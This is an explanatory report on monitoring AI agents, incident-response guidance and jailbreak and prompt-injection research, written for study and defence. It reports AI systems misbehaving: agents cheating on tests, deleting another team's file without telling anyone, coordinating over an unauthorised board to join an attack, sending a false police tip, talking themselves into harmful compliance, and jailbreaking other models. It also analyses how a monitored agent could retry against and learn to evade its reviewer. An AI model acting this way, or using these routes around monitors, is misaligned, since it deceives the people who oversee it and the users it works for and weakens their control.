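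False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because one agent can take thousands of actions in a job. The first version of the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, an honest agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 98% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A developer who shut down every agent after its first alarm would shut down nearly all the honest ones, so someone has to investigate first. If the investigators are busy, or have seen hundreds of false alarms that week, c will be much lower than the monitor's catch rate.

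The robustness researcher also expected attacks to improve. Monitors in 2023 could probably catch 5% of bad queries at the required false positive rate, but attackers might learn to evade them more than 95% of the time, especially once models accepted images. If evasion reached 99%, the monitors would catch a 100-query plot only 63% of the time. The control researcher thought images were manageable, since a monitor can ignore them and read only the text of the model's answers, and suspected that published attacks had high success rates because testers could retry freely. The robustness researcher confirmed this for one of the papers, but said others had reported similar rates against models with several layers of defence. No one had publicly tested the combination of monitoring and bans, so the argument could not be settled with evidence.

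Even a very good defence can fail if enough people attack it. If 200 people each attempt a 100-query plot and each has a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one succeeds in doing so is 70%. The control researcher therefore proposed a tripwire. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into customers of the service, the company would either shut the service down or pay for enough extra review to make escaping notice five times less likely. The extra review would reduce the 70% chance to 21%.

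### Many copies of one model

One company's customers are very unlikely to include 200 bioterrorists, but a company may well run 200 copies of an agent, and each copy gets a first attempt. If 100 copies each have the 2% chance of success calculated above, and the developer removes only the copies it catches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.

The developer can do much better by treating all copies as one attacker. If the copies attack one after another and the developer stops all of them when it catches the first, their combined chance of success is back to 2%. But this works only if the developer acts before the other copies attack. If all 100 make their first attempt at the same moment, each with a 1% chance, at least one succeeds 63% of the time. The developer will almost certainly catch some of the others, but too late to prevent that success.

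These figures are based on the assumption that the copies are independent, so they overstate the danger when the copies behave alike. If a hundred copies send a monitor the same flawed argument, that is closer to one attempt than to a hundred. The copies benefit from their numbers only if they try different things or tell each other what failed.

Agents have already shared information in ways their developer did not intend. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, the evaluator METR investigated security tests that OpenAI ran in July 2026. METR found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI says these were research systems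 with reduced safeguards. Still, a copy that reads about another copy's failure before its own first attempt is effectively retrying.

### Failures that no one notices

In the bioterrorism plan, customers don't learn that they have failed until the company bans them. A code reviewer can't hide its verdict this way, because an agent has to know whether its program can go live. Honest agents also routinely have code rejected, fix the problem and resubmit it, so resubmitting arouses no suspicion. At least one model has tried again to get its work past a judge that had rejected it. The agent can also learn something from each rejection about what the reviewer looks for. The control researcher saw a similar trade-off with chatbots, where refusing moderately suspicious queries prevents some harm but lets users learn from the refusals.

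Other failures stay hidden for a long time because no one is looking for them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga, which sells security products, lists recent delays. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and no one detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Neither case was a failed attack on a monitor, but the delays give reason to doubt that developers would quickly notice a failed attack that did no visible damage.

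Responding late to an attack can be as harmful as not noticing it. Suppose the attacker whose failures each have a 50% chance of being caught can keep trying until the developer stops it. Ten more attempts after a monitor catches it raise its overall chance of success from 2% to 11%, and a hundred raise it to 64%.

### Acting on an alarm

When a company catches a bioterrorist, it closes the account and calls the police. When it catches its own model attacking, it has to withdraw or repair every copy of a product that other people are using. Retraining may not stop the attacks, since training against a monitor can teach a model to evade the monitor.

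Many organisations that use agents have no automatic response. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports that 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it. Waiting for approval may be safe if the action can't go ahead in the meantime, but logging alone leaves the agent free to try again. If a monitor notices half the failures and people act on only a tenth of those, c is 5%, and an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt eventually succeeds 17% of the time.

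The US government has begun to advise developers on what to do after an alarm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the guidance applies to existing systems.

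The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. They exclude actions that result from a prompt injection, because they regard the injected text as an instruction. If the refund agent hides an order in a comment and the reviewer obeys it, the refund agent's conduct could therefore be a control incident, but the reviewer's approval would count as an instructed action. Investigators who looked only at the reviewer might conclude that an outsider had attacked it.

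NIST, NSA and CISA also define near-misses as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. A failed attempt to manipulate a reviewer would probably qualify. The agencies advise developers to decide in advance how they will respond to particular events, automate the enforcement, and build ways to block or terminate agents rapidly after an incident or a near-miss. Speed matters because, as MeriTalk reports, participants in a NIST workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react. If developers followed this advice, a failed attempt would be far more likely to prevent the model from trying again.

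Other practices limit how an agent might regain its retries. The agencies recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, which makes it harder for copies to pool what they learn. They also tell developers to look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring, either of which could let it practise unobserved. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, and should check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. Without such a policy, an agent that disabled its monitor could fail without consequence.

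The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies add only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy agents, like the online shop in the refund example. In its announcement, however, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices. The Mitiga executive objects that the guidance overlooks the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts, and recommends that companies keep activity records where the agent can't alter them. That advice suits the shop, which can't inspect the model's weights or retrain it but can keep its own record of every rejected submission and suspend the agent's access when the submissions start to look like attempts to get around the reviewer.

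## The view that resisting jailbreaks says little about the model's own conduct

The online shop has to choose a model for its agent before it has any record of how the agent behaves. It can look up how often jailbreaks work on each candidate. On the third view, those results are a poor guide to whether the agent will remove the refund check without being asked, because that depends on what the model is trying to achieve and which shortcuts it will take.

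### The four combinations

If resistance to jailbreaks and good aims are separate properties, a model can have either without the other:

| | Good aims | Bad aims |
|---|---|---|
| Resists jailbreaks | Refuses to help a stranger steal card numbers, however the stranger words it, and leaves the refund check alone | Refuses the stranger just as firmly, but secretly weakens the refund check for its own ends |
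| Yields to jailbreaks | Does honest work for the shop, but gives a poison recipe to someone who claims to be writing a novel | Weakens the refund check, but an investigator who jailbreaks it can get it to admit this |

Models that comply with harmful requests but show no sign of pursuing harm themselves are the easiest examples to find. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped testers plan terrorist attacks, design bioweapons and make drugs, with little resistance. Anthropic ran these tests with some outside safeguards switched off. Its concerns about the two models mostly involved misuse, and a tester had to request the harmful help each time.

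A model that resists jailbreaks but has bad aims would be the most worrying, because it would look safe in the tests developers rely on.

Resistance to manipulation is a large part of what the shop needs from its reviewer model, because a reviewer with good aims is still useless if the shop's other model, the agent, can talk it into approving anything. The agent's own resistance to manipulation by strangers matters much less if the agent itself is causing the trouble.

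### Why a model with bad aims could pass

Suppose a model is trying to weaken the shop's controls on refunds, and a stranger asks it how to make a nerve agent. Refusing would help the model's plan more than answering, which wouldn't help at all, because developers are more willing to deploy models that refuse. The model could therefore get a perfect score on a jailbreak test without giving up any of its goals. It would need the skill to recognize disguised requests, but having bad aims wouldn't reduce that skill.

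How much a developer learns from a pass therefore depends on how often a model with bad aims would also pass. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has bad aims, and that a model with good aims would pass the test 80% of the time:

| Chance that a model with bad aims passes | Suspicion after a pass |
|---|---|
| 40% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 12% |

In the last row, the model with bad aims tries harder than an honest one to look safe, so passing is weak evidence of bad aims. Someone who thinks good values make models refuse will expect something like the first row, while someone who thinks refusal is a separate skill will expect the second.

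The argument is weaker when a stranger asks for something that would also serve the model's own aims, such as help switching off a monitor. Refusing would then work against those aims, so a test made up of such requests could reveal more about them. Most jailbreak tests instead use requests about weapons and crimes.

### Better behaved and more dangerous

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often as they had with the previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, but thought it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any of the company's earlier models. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low.

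A more capable model can do more damage with each bad action, and people also tend to give it longer jobs with less supervision. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but handles four times as many tasks alone, it will misbehave twice as often overall, and each incident may be worse. Mythos Preview, for example, could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help, and largely for this reason Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. The company wrote that the model rarely takes misaligned actions, but that those actions can be very concerning.

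Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its own staff widely use an early version of the model. It also warned that its current methods could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned action in much more advanced systems.

The card is weaker evidence for the third view than it first appears, because resistance to misuse and good conduct both improved from one model to the next, as they would if they had a common cause. The card does show that neither resistance nor conduct is enough to determine how dangerous a model is. A developer who argued from the fall in successful misuse that Mythos Preview needed less monitoring than Opus 4.6 would have been wrong.

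Even the best-behaved model can misbehave some of the time. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly banned. None of the prompts told the models to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models cheated, and Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8% of 475 runs. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models admitted less than half the time that it was wrong. The true rates may be higher, because the institute used another model to find the cheating and it may have missed some.

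### Jailbreak rates and cheating rates

If resisting jailbreaks and behaving well are separate properties, the models that are hardest to jailbreak should not reliably be the ones that behave best. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh AI security company that runs public jailbreaking competitions, began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports results for many models on the same set of tests, so it offers a way to check this prediction.

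The tracker's jailbreak tests measure the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Its cheating test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

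Gray Swan's front page shows both kinds of result for three of the newest models:

| Model | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, which is weak evidence against the third view. Two unrelated rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and two of these models come from the same company. The chemical and biological tests are also so similar that they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

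Results on prompt injection are more mixed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant, with a 2.3% and 2.5% chance of giving in at least once over 15 attacks. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's on injection and so did well on both tests, which makes Faisal's claim that the leaderboard "flips" between them too strong. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gave in to injections 94.3% of the time, and Nvidia's open models were also among those that cheated most.

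Across the whole range of models, resistance and good conduct seem to go together, though the two rankings differ somewhat among the top models. Those differences are hard to interpret because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%.

Even a strong correlation would not settle whether training a model to resist jailbreaks also makes it cheat less. A company that spends heavily on safety will probably train its models to do both, so the two behaviors will improve together even if neither kind of training affects the other behavior. A better test would be to take two copies of the same model, train one only to resist jailbreaks, and compare how often each copy cheats.

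Roughly half of that experiment took place before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheats least on the tracker. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, describes an early variant that ran without the separate classifiers OpenAI uses to block dangerous biology requests. The variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, which SecureBio reported on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, and SecureBio had received the new launch candidates by November 6. A developer can evidently change how a model answers one kind of request very quickly. It would be surprising if the model's general aims had changed as much in those few days, but completing the experiment would require a cheating rate for both variants.

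With the classifiers on, every variant refused throughout. A finished product's low jailbreak rate can therefore come from a filter around the model, and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop a coding agent from loosening a test.

Cheating rates are also limited evidence about a model's aims, because a patient model with bad aims might avoid cheating on small tasks for the same reason it refuses strangers' requests. But the rates do measure a habit, and that habit can do a lot of damage. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At 0.8% per chance, an agent that gets 100 chances has a 55% probability of cheating at least once. The habit may also spread to other behavior. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026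 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

So far, resisting jailbreaks has meant resisting someone else's persuasion. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that a model can also persuade itself. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers had built these by taking models that refused harmful requests and training them further on mathematics, science or code. This training was not meant to affect refusals.

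Yong and Bach sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Another model rated how harmful the answers were. The rate of harmful answers rose from less than 5% before reasoning training to between 60% and 95% after it.

In many cases the chain of thought contained an excuse the user had never offered. One model, asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, first noted that this was a serious crime. It then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and wrote the plan. Others decided that the question must be hypothetical or for a story. Such excuses accompanied 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find the excuses and checked its results against 250 chains of thought they had labelled by hand. When GPT-5 reported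 an excuse, it was right about 94% of the time, and it found 93% of the excuses in the hand-labelled sample.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of these cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its chain of thought. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time.

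To find out what had changed, Yong and Bach examined the internal activity of one model with 7 billion weights. They identified one pattern that accompanied complying and another that accompanied perceiving a request as harmful. Reasoning training had made the compliance pattern much stronger, even before the model started its chain of thought. The harm pattern weakened after the model wrote an excuse, and when the researchers strengthened it again at that point, the model went back to refusing.

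The repair took just 50 examples of reasoning about safety. With these added to the training data, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned about as well as before. These were fairly small open models, and the result applies to plain requests, so it doesn't mean that 50 examples would protect a leading model against a skilled attacker.

These results fit the third view in one respect. A thousand examples of puzzles and science problems removed most of one model's refusals, and 50 examples restored them. If refusals reflected a model's deepest aims, they should be harder to remove by accident.

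They also make the separation less clear, because the user asked for the harm but the model produced the argument for complying. A coding agent could do the same without a harmful request. It might recognise that removing the refund check is forbidden, then suppose that another part of the system must already check refunds, and go ahead. Yong and Bach didn't test this, but they found that the excuses one model writes for itself can jailbreak other models, which is a good reason to keep an agent's reasoning away from the model that reviews its work.

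### Are jailbreaks themselves evidence of misalignment?

Some people who worry about misalignment reject the third view. They point out that "don't help people cause serious harm" is about as simple as a moral rule can be, that the training data is full of examples of it, and that developers have spent years reinforcing it. Models clearly understand the rule, yet many have broken it when someone put the request in the past tense, translated it into Zulu or formatted it as computer data. On this account, training taught the models narrower habits that look like the rule in the situations that came up in training, rather than the rule itself. If developers can't instil even this rule, we have little reason to trust that they have instilled harder ones.

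The argument is aimed at optimists who expect capable models to pick up human values almost automatically because human writing is full of those values, and it is quite strong against that position. But a jailbreak can work in several ways, and not all of them reflect badly on a model's values.

A pharmacist who unknowingly fills a forged prescription has been careless, but has not shown bad values. Some jailbreaks similarly tell a false story in which helping would be right, and the model's mistake is to believe it. Those who think jailbreak resistance does reflect a model's own conduct reply that many jailbreaks contain no such story. Translating a request for a nerve agent into Zulu doesn't make it less harmful, and a pharmacist who knowingly filled a forged prescription because it was in another language would be more than careless.

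Yong and Bach's results bear on this dispute, although no one was attacking their models. The classification test supports the critics, since the models could recognise the harm and helped anyway. The internal measurements partly support the defenders, since the model seems to have been partly misled by an excuse it had made up itself. By the time it answered, the excuse had weakened its perception of the harm, and restoring that perception restored the refusal.

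Another defence is that a language model can play many characters. Some jailbreaks get it to switch from the helpful assistant to someone with no scruples, so the assistant's values may be intact while a different character answers. This could matter to a developer deciding what to retrain, but it matters less to the shop, which is affected by whatever the model does in any character.

Calling a model misaligned because at least one input makes it misbehave is also too strict. People can be manipulated too, and a secure computer system lets in anyone who enters the right password. The judgment should depend on how hard such inputs are to find and how likely the model is to receive one in its work.

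A successful jailbreak counts as misuse, not misalignment, because the model did what the user wanted. But it is still evidence of how well the model's training generalises. Suppose a developer penalises a coding agent whenever it deletes a test that its program fails. The developer hopes the agent will learn not to cheat, but it might learn only not to delete tests, and loosen them instead. A model that refuses a request in English but grants it in Zulu has also learned a narrower rule than its developer intended. If a model is often jailbroken, its developer should therefore be less confident that its good behaviour in training will continue in new situations.

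The inference is much weaker in the other direction. A developer may have stopped the jailbreaks by patching them one at a time or adding a filter, and neither would make the agent less likely to loosen the test. To find out whether it will, the developer has to give the agent a test it could loosen, in a setting unlike those it was trained in, and check what it does.

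## How well AI models attack other AI models

The three views disagree partly about facts, starting with whether a strong model can reliably jailbreak a weaker one. A monitor is often an older, weaker model than the agent it watches. If strong models can usually jailbreak weaker ones, such a monitor protects the online shop only as long as the agent doesn't attack it.

### Four attackers and nine targets

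Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, had four reasoning models attack nine widely used models and reported an overall success rate of 97.14%. Each attacker got a written brief that set its goal, suggested ways to persuade the target and explained how to handle refusals. It then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without human intervention. The goals were 70 harmful requests on subjects such as poisons and cybercrime. Three models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets. The researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and their scores agreed closely with the models' average.

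The 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score at least once. Each request had 360 chances, because four attackers each spent ten turns on each of nine targets. The figure measures how often at least one attacker eventually breaks at least one target, which is much higher than the chance that a particular attacker breaks a particular target. The share of individual replies with the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime, but many of the replies counted came early in a conversation, before the attacker had asked for anything harmful.

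A developer choosing a monitor would learn more from the spread across targets. For seven of the nine, this is the share of requests on which at least one attacker got the top score:

| Target | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The four attacker models together jailbroke Claude 4 Sonnet on only two requests. Llama 3.1 70B was far more resistant than the much larger DeepSeek-V3, so size doesn't explain the differences in resistance.

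The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 got the top score from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often told the target which tactics it was about to use, or lost track of its role and began steering the conversation towards safety. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew once it had succeeded, citing ethical concerns. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

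When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly, without an attacker, the targets rarely produced anything harmful. When they used DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, as the attacker on a random sample of requests, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. They conclude that reasoning ability is essential to such attacks, and warn of an "alignment regression" in which each generation of models gets better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. Results from one weak attacker are limited evidence for the first claim, and the study can't establish the second because it didn't compare successive generations of attackers.

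### The capability gap

A larger study, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), used more than 600 pairings of attacker and target to test directly how much the attacker's advantage matters. ("Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Models with safety training often refuse to attack others, so the researchers first trained 22 open models to stop refusing. These models then attacked 29 targets using four published methods, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. Each pairing's score is the share of requests on which any attempt succeeded, using whichever method worked best.

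The researchers measured a model's capability by the share of questions it answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score to log-odds, so that a score of a becomes ln(a / (1 − a)). The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. If A is the attack success rate, their median curve is ln(A / (1 − A)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79. Plotted against the gap, A follows an S shape, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. For a few pairs of scores, the formula gives:

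| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 83% |
| 80% | 65% | 63% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 65% | 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 80% | 4% |

This is a problem for a developer who chooses a weak monitor because weak models are easier to trust. The first row could describe a new flagship monitored by an older model. Replacing the older model with one as capable as the flagship would cut the predicted rate from 83% to 31%, but the developer would have less reason to trust the new monitor.

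The rates assume up to 25 attempts, but a monitored agent may not get that many. If every request were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an 83% chance of success over 25 attempts would mean about a 7% chance per attempt. If each failure also had a 50% chance of ending the attack, the agent's overall chance of success would fall to about 13%. So a penalty for failure helps a lot even when the monitor is much weaker than the agent, though 13% is still a serious risk if a successful attack deletes a customer database.

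Good safety training can make a target much harder to attack than the capability gap would predict. Four early Llama models resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. The researchers suspect that Meta's training contributed to this, and note that the Llama 2 models also refused some harmless requests. Such refusals are an annoyance in a chatbot, but a model that reviews code would reject honest work if it were similarly overcautious, and its developer might make it less strict or stop investigating its alarms.

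A test score is also an imperfect measure of attacking skill. The attacking models' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with their scores in science and engineering. The researchers speculate that modelling how others think helps with both attacks and tests in those subjects, but better models score higher in nearly every subject, so the correlation doesn't establish that. A developer who tests a new agent only for dangerous technical knowledge could miss that it is unusually persuasive.

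Some small attackers do much better than the curve predicts. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, describes billion-parameter models that were trained with reinforcement learning to elicit particular behaviours from a target and succeeded against much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework might miss such attackers, but note that a model trained to break one target often does poorly against newer ones. Such an attacker also needs many interactions with its target or something very similar.

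### Practising on another model

Attack transfer matters most when an attacker can't practise on the real target, for example because the first attack the shop's agent rejected would raise an alarm.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models from three families and sampled ten answers to each prompt. They then measured how similarly each pair of models represents text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly to it, and calculated how much the two models' sets overlapped.

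Jailbreaks were more likely to transfer the more strongly they worked on the first model and the more similar the two models were. Every very similar pair shared jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights.

A second experiment suggests that similarity between models causes some of the transfer of jailbreaks. When Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, the two became more similar internally, and jailbreaks made for the imitator worked better on the original. The original never had to answer a harmful request, so a developer watching for suspicious queries would have had nothing to detect. The researchers see this as a reason to protect a model with separate classifiers instead of relying only on safety training.

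When an agent and its monitor come from the same family of models, the agent may be the best available stand-in for the monitor for testing attacks. It is less clear whether the agent could exploit this. Sharing similar internal representations with the monitor doesn't mean the agent can tell which inputs would fool it, and to find out by experiment, the agent would still need somewhere to run a copy of itself.

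#### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

The direction of transfer matters too, and the best evidence on this comes from attacks written by people. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition to attack AI agents. Afterwards they took 2,679 injections that had worked on at least one of the 13 models in the competition and ran them against all 13 and two others.

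The 44 injections in this set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Injections that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. An attacker therefore gains little by developing injections against a weak model. An attacker who finds a way to break a well-defended model can probably also break most weaker models, which include many monitors.

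Dziemian and colleagues note that participants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Forty-four attacks is also a small sample, but the gap between 0% and 44% is too large to dismiss.

In *SoK*, a survey with its own tests, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well prompts from 13 published jailbreak methods transfer to other models. They built the prompts on four models and tried them on three small open ones. Average success on the new targets ranged from 3.73% to 43.42%, depending on the method. The method that transferred best also used the most tokens, about 444,000 per request in a separate test on one model.

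Three of the methods worked better on the new targets than on the models their prompts were first used against. Xu and colleagues suggest that a prompt built against a well-defended model can fail there and still get past a weaker one. That would agree with the competition results, but one of the three methods changes every request in the same way for every model, so its prompts gained nothing from being tested on a strong one. For that method, the new targets were probably just easier to break.

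A model can also devise its own attack methods. *AutoRISE* (2026) let an agent rewrite the program that generated its attacks, and the agent found strategies that transferred across five families of models. The agent did worse when it could only adjust the settings or only choose from a library of existing methods. This comparison used a single target, GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the advantage would be as large against better-defended models.

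#### Attacks that do not transfer

Other attacks are tied to the model they came from. *Snare* (2026) studied strings of characters that an algorithm tunes to break a particular model. The researchers lightly retrained copies of several models to defend against such strings. Strings tuned on an original almost never worked on its retrained copy, and strings tuned on the copy almost never worked on the original. Tuned strings probably depend on details that a little training can disturb, while a persuasive argument in plain language doesn't. That would explain why the strings rarely transferred between near-identical models, despite the finding that similar models share jailbreaks.

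*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that, in experiments with image classifiers, changes to the images often fooled other classifiers too, but changes made directly to a classifier's internal activity almost never did. This is little reassurance for someone running a monitor, because an agent normally can't access the monitor's internals and would attack through text instead. Text is an ordinary input, as images are for a classifier, so these attacks can transfer.

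The result in *Snare* is more useful to developers. Some extra private training could make the monitor differ from any model the agent can practise on, and this might be an easy way to stop tuned strings from working. The training would probably help less against an agent that has worked out a convincing reason for the monitor to approve its program.

### How well defences hold in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues describe one of the largest public tests of how well agents resist prompt injections. Gray Swan ran the competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Over about three weeks, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent did an ordinary job, such as checking a user's email, and the attacker controlled one piece of what it read. An injection usually counted as a success only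 if the agent did something harmful and its final message to the user showed no sign of it.

Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of all attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate as people made more attempts. The share of scenarios in which attackers eventually succeeded was much higher, at 13 of the 37 main scenarios for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

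Unlike most real outsiders, participants could read the conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. A misaligned agent would have some of these advantages, because it works in the same system as its reviewer and is trying to get something specific approved.

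More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its attack success rate was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The researchers conclude that the developer's training matters more than capability. This doesn't refute the capability curve, which describes jailbreaks by models of varying strength, but it means that using a more capable monitor may not be enough.

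These results are for models from 2025, and the organisers have kept testing newer ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026. Gray Swan has since opened a three-week bug bounty with prizes for injecting instructions into agents as companies deploy them.

#### Layers of classifiers

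Most developers add classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, expecting that an attack which fools one layer will fail at the next. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a set of classifiers that cut the success rate of existing attacks to 0% on clearly dangerous requests. An attack designed for layered defences still succeeded on 71% of those requests, and on 33% when the attacker had no access to the classifiers. The test favoured the defence, because the researchers had set the classifiers to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than would be acceptable in most products.

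Xu and colleagues compared five defences on two small models. The most effective one uses the model's internal activity to block a request before the model answers. It cut the success rates of 11 of the 13 attack methods by at least 96% on both models. It was much less effective against the other two, one of which translates requests into other languages while the other spreads the attack over several turns. It cut the success rate of the multi-turn method by 32% on one model and 46% on the other.

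The reasoning models also jailbroke their targets through conversation. As a simple defence, Hagendorff and colleagues added a reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if anything earlier in the conversation had encouraged or escalated towards harm. With this reminder, only 5 of 900 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 got the top score. They tested the defence on ten requests with one attacker, and did not measure how often it made targets refuse harmless requests.

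A monitor can avoid much of this danger if it judges each submission separately and doesn't talk to the agent, because the agent then can't build rapport or escalate gradually. But a monitor that has no access to earlier submissions also can't detect that the agent has sent the same program five times with a different excuse each time. This is another reason for the shop to keep its own record of rejections.

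### Training against model-written attacks

Developers increasingly use AI models to find weaknesses in other models before anyone else does. Automated attacks seem to be at least as effective as manual ones. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an earlier study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may be more skilled, which could explain part of the difference.

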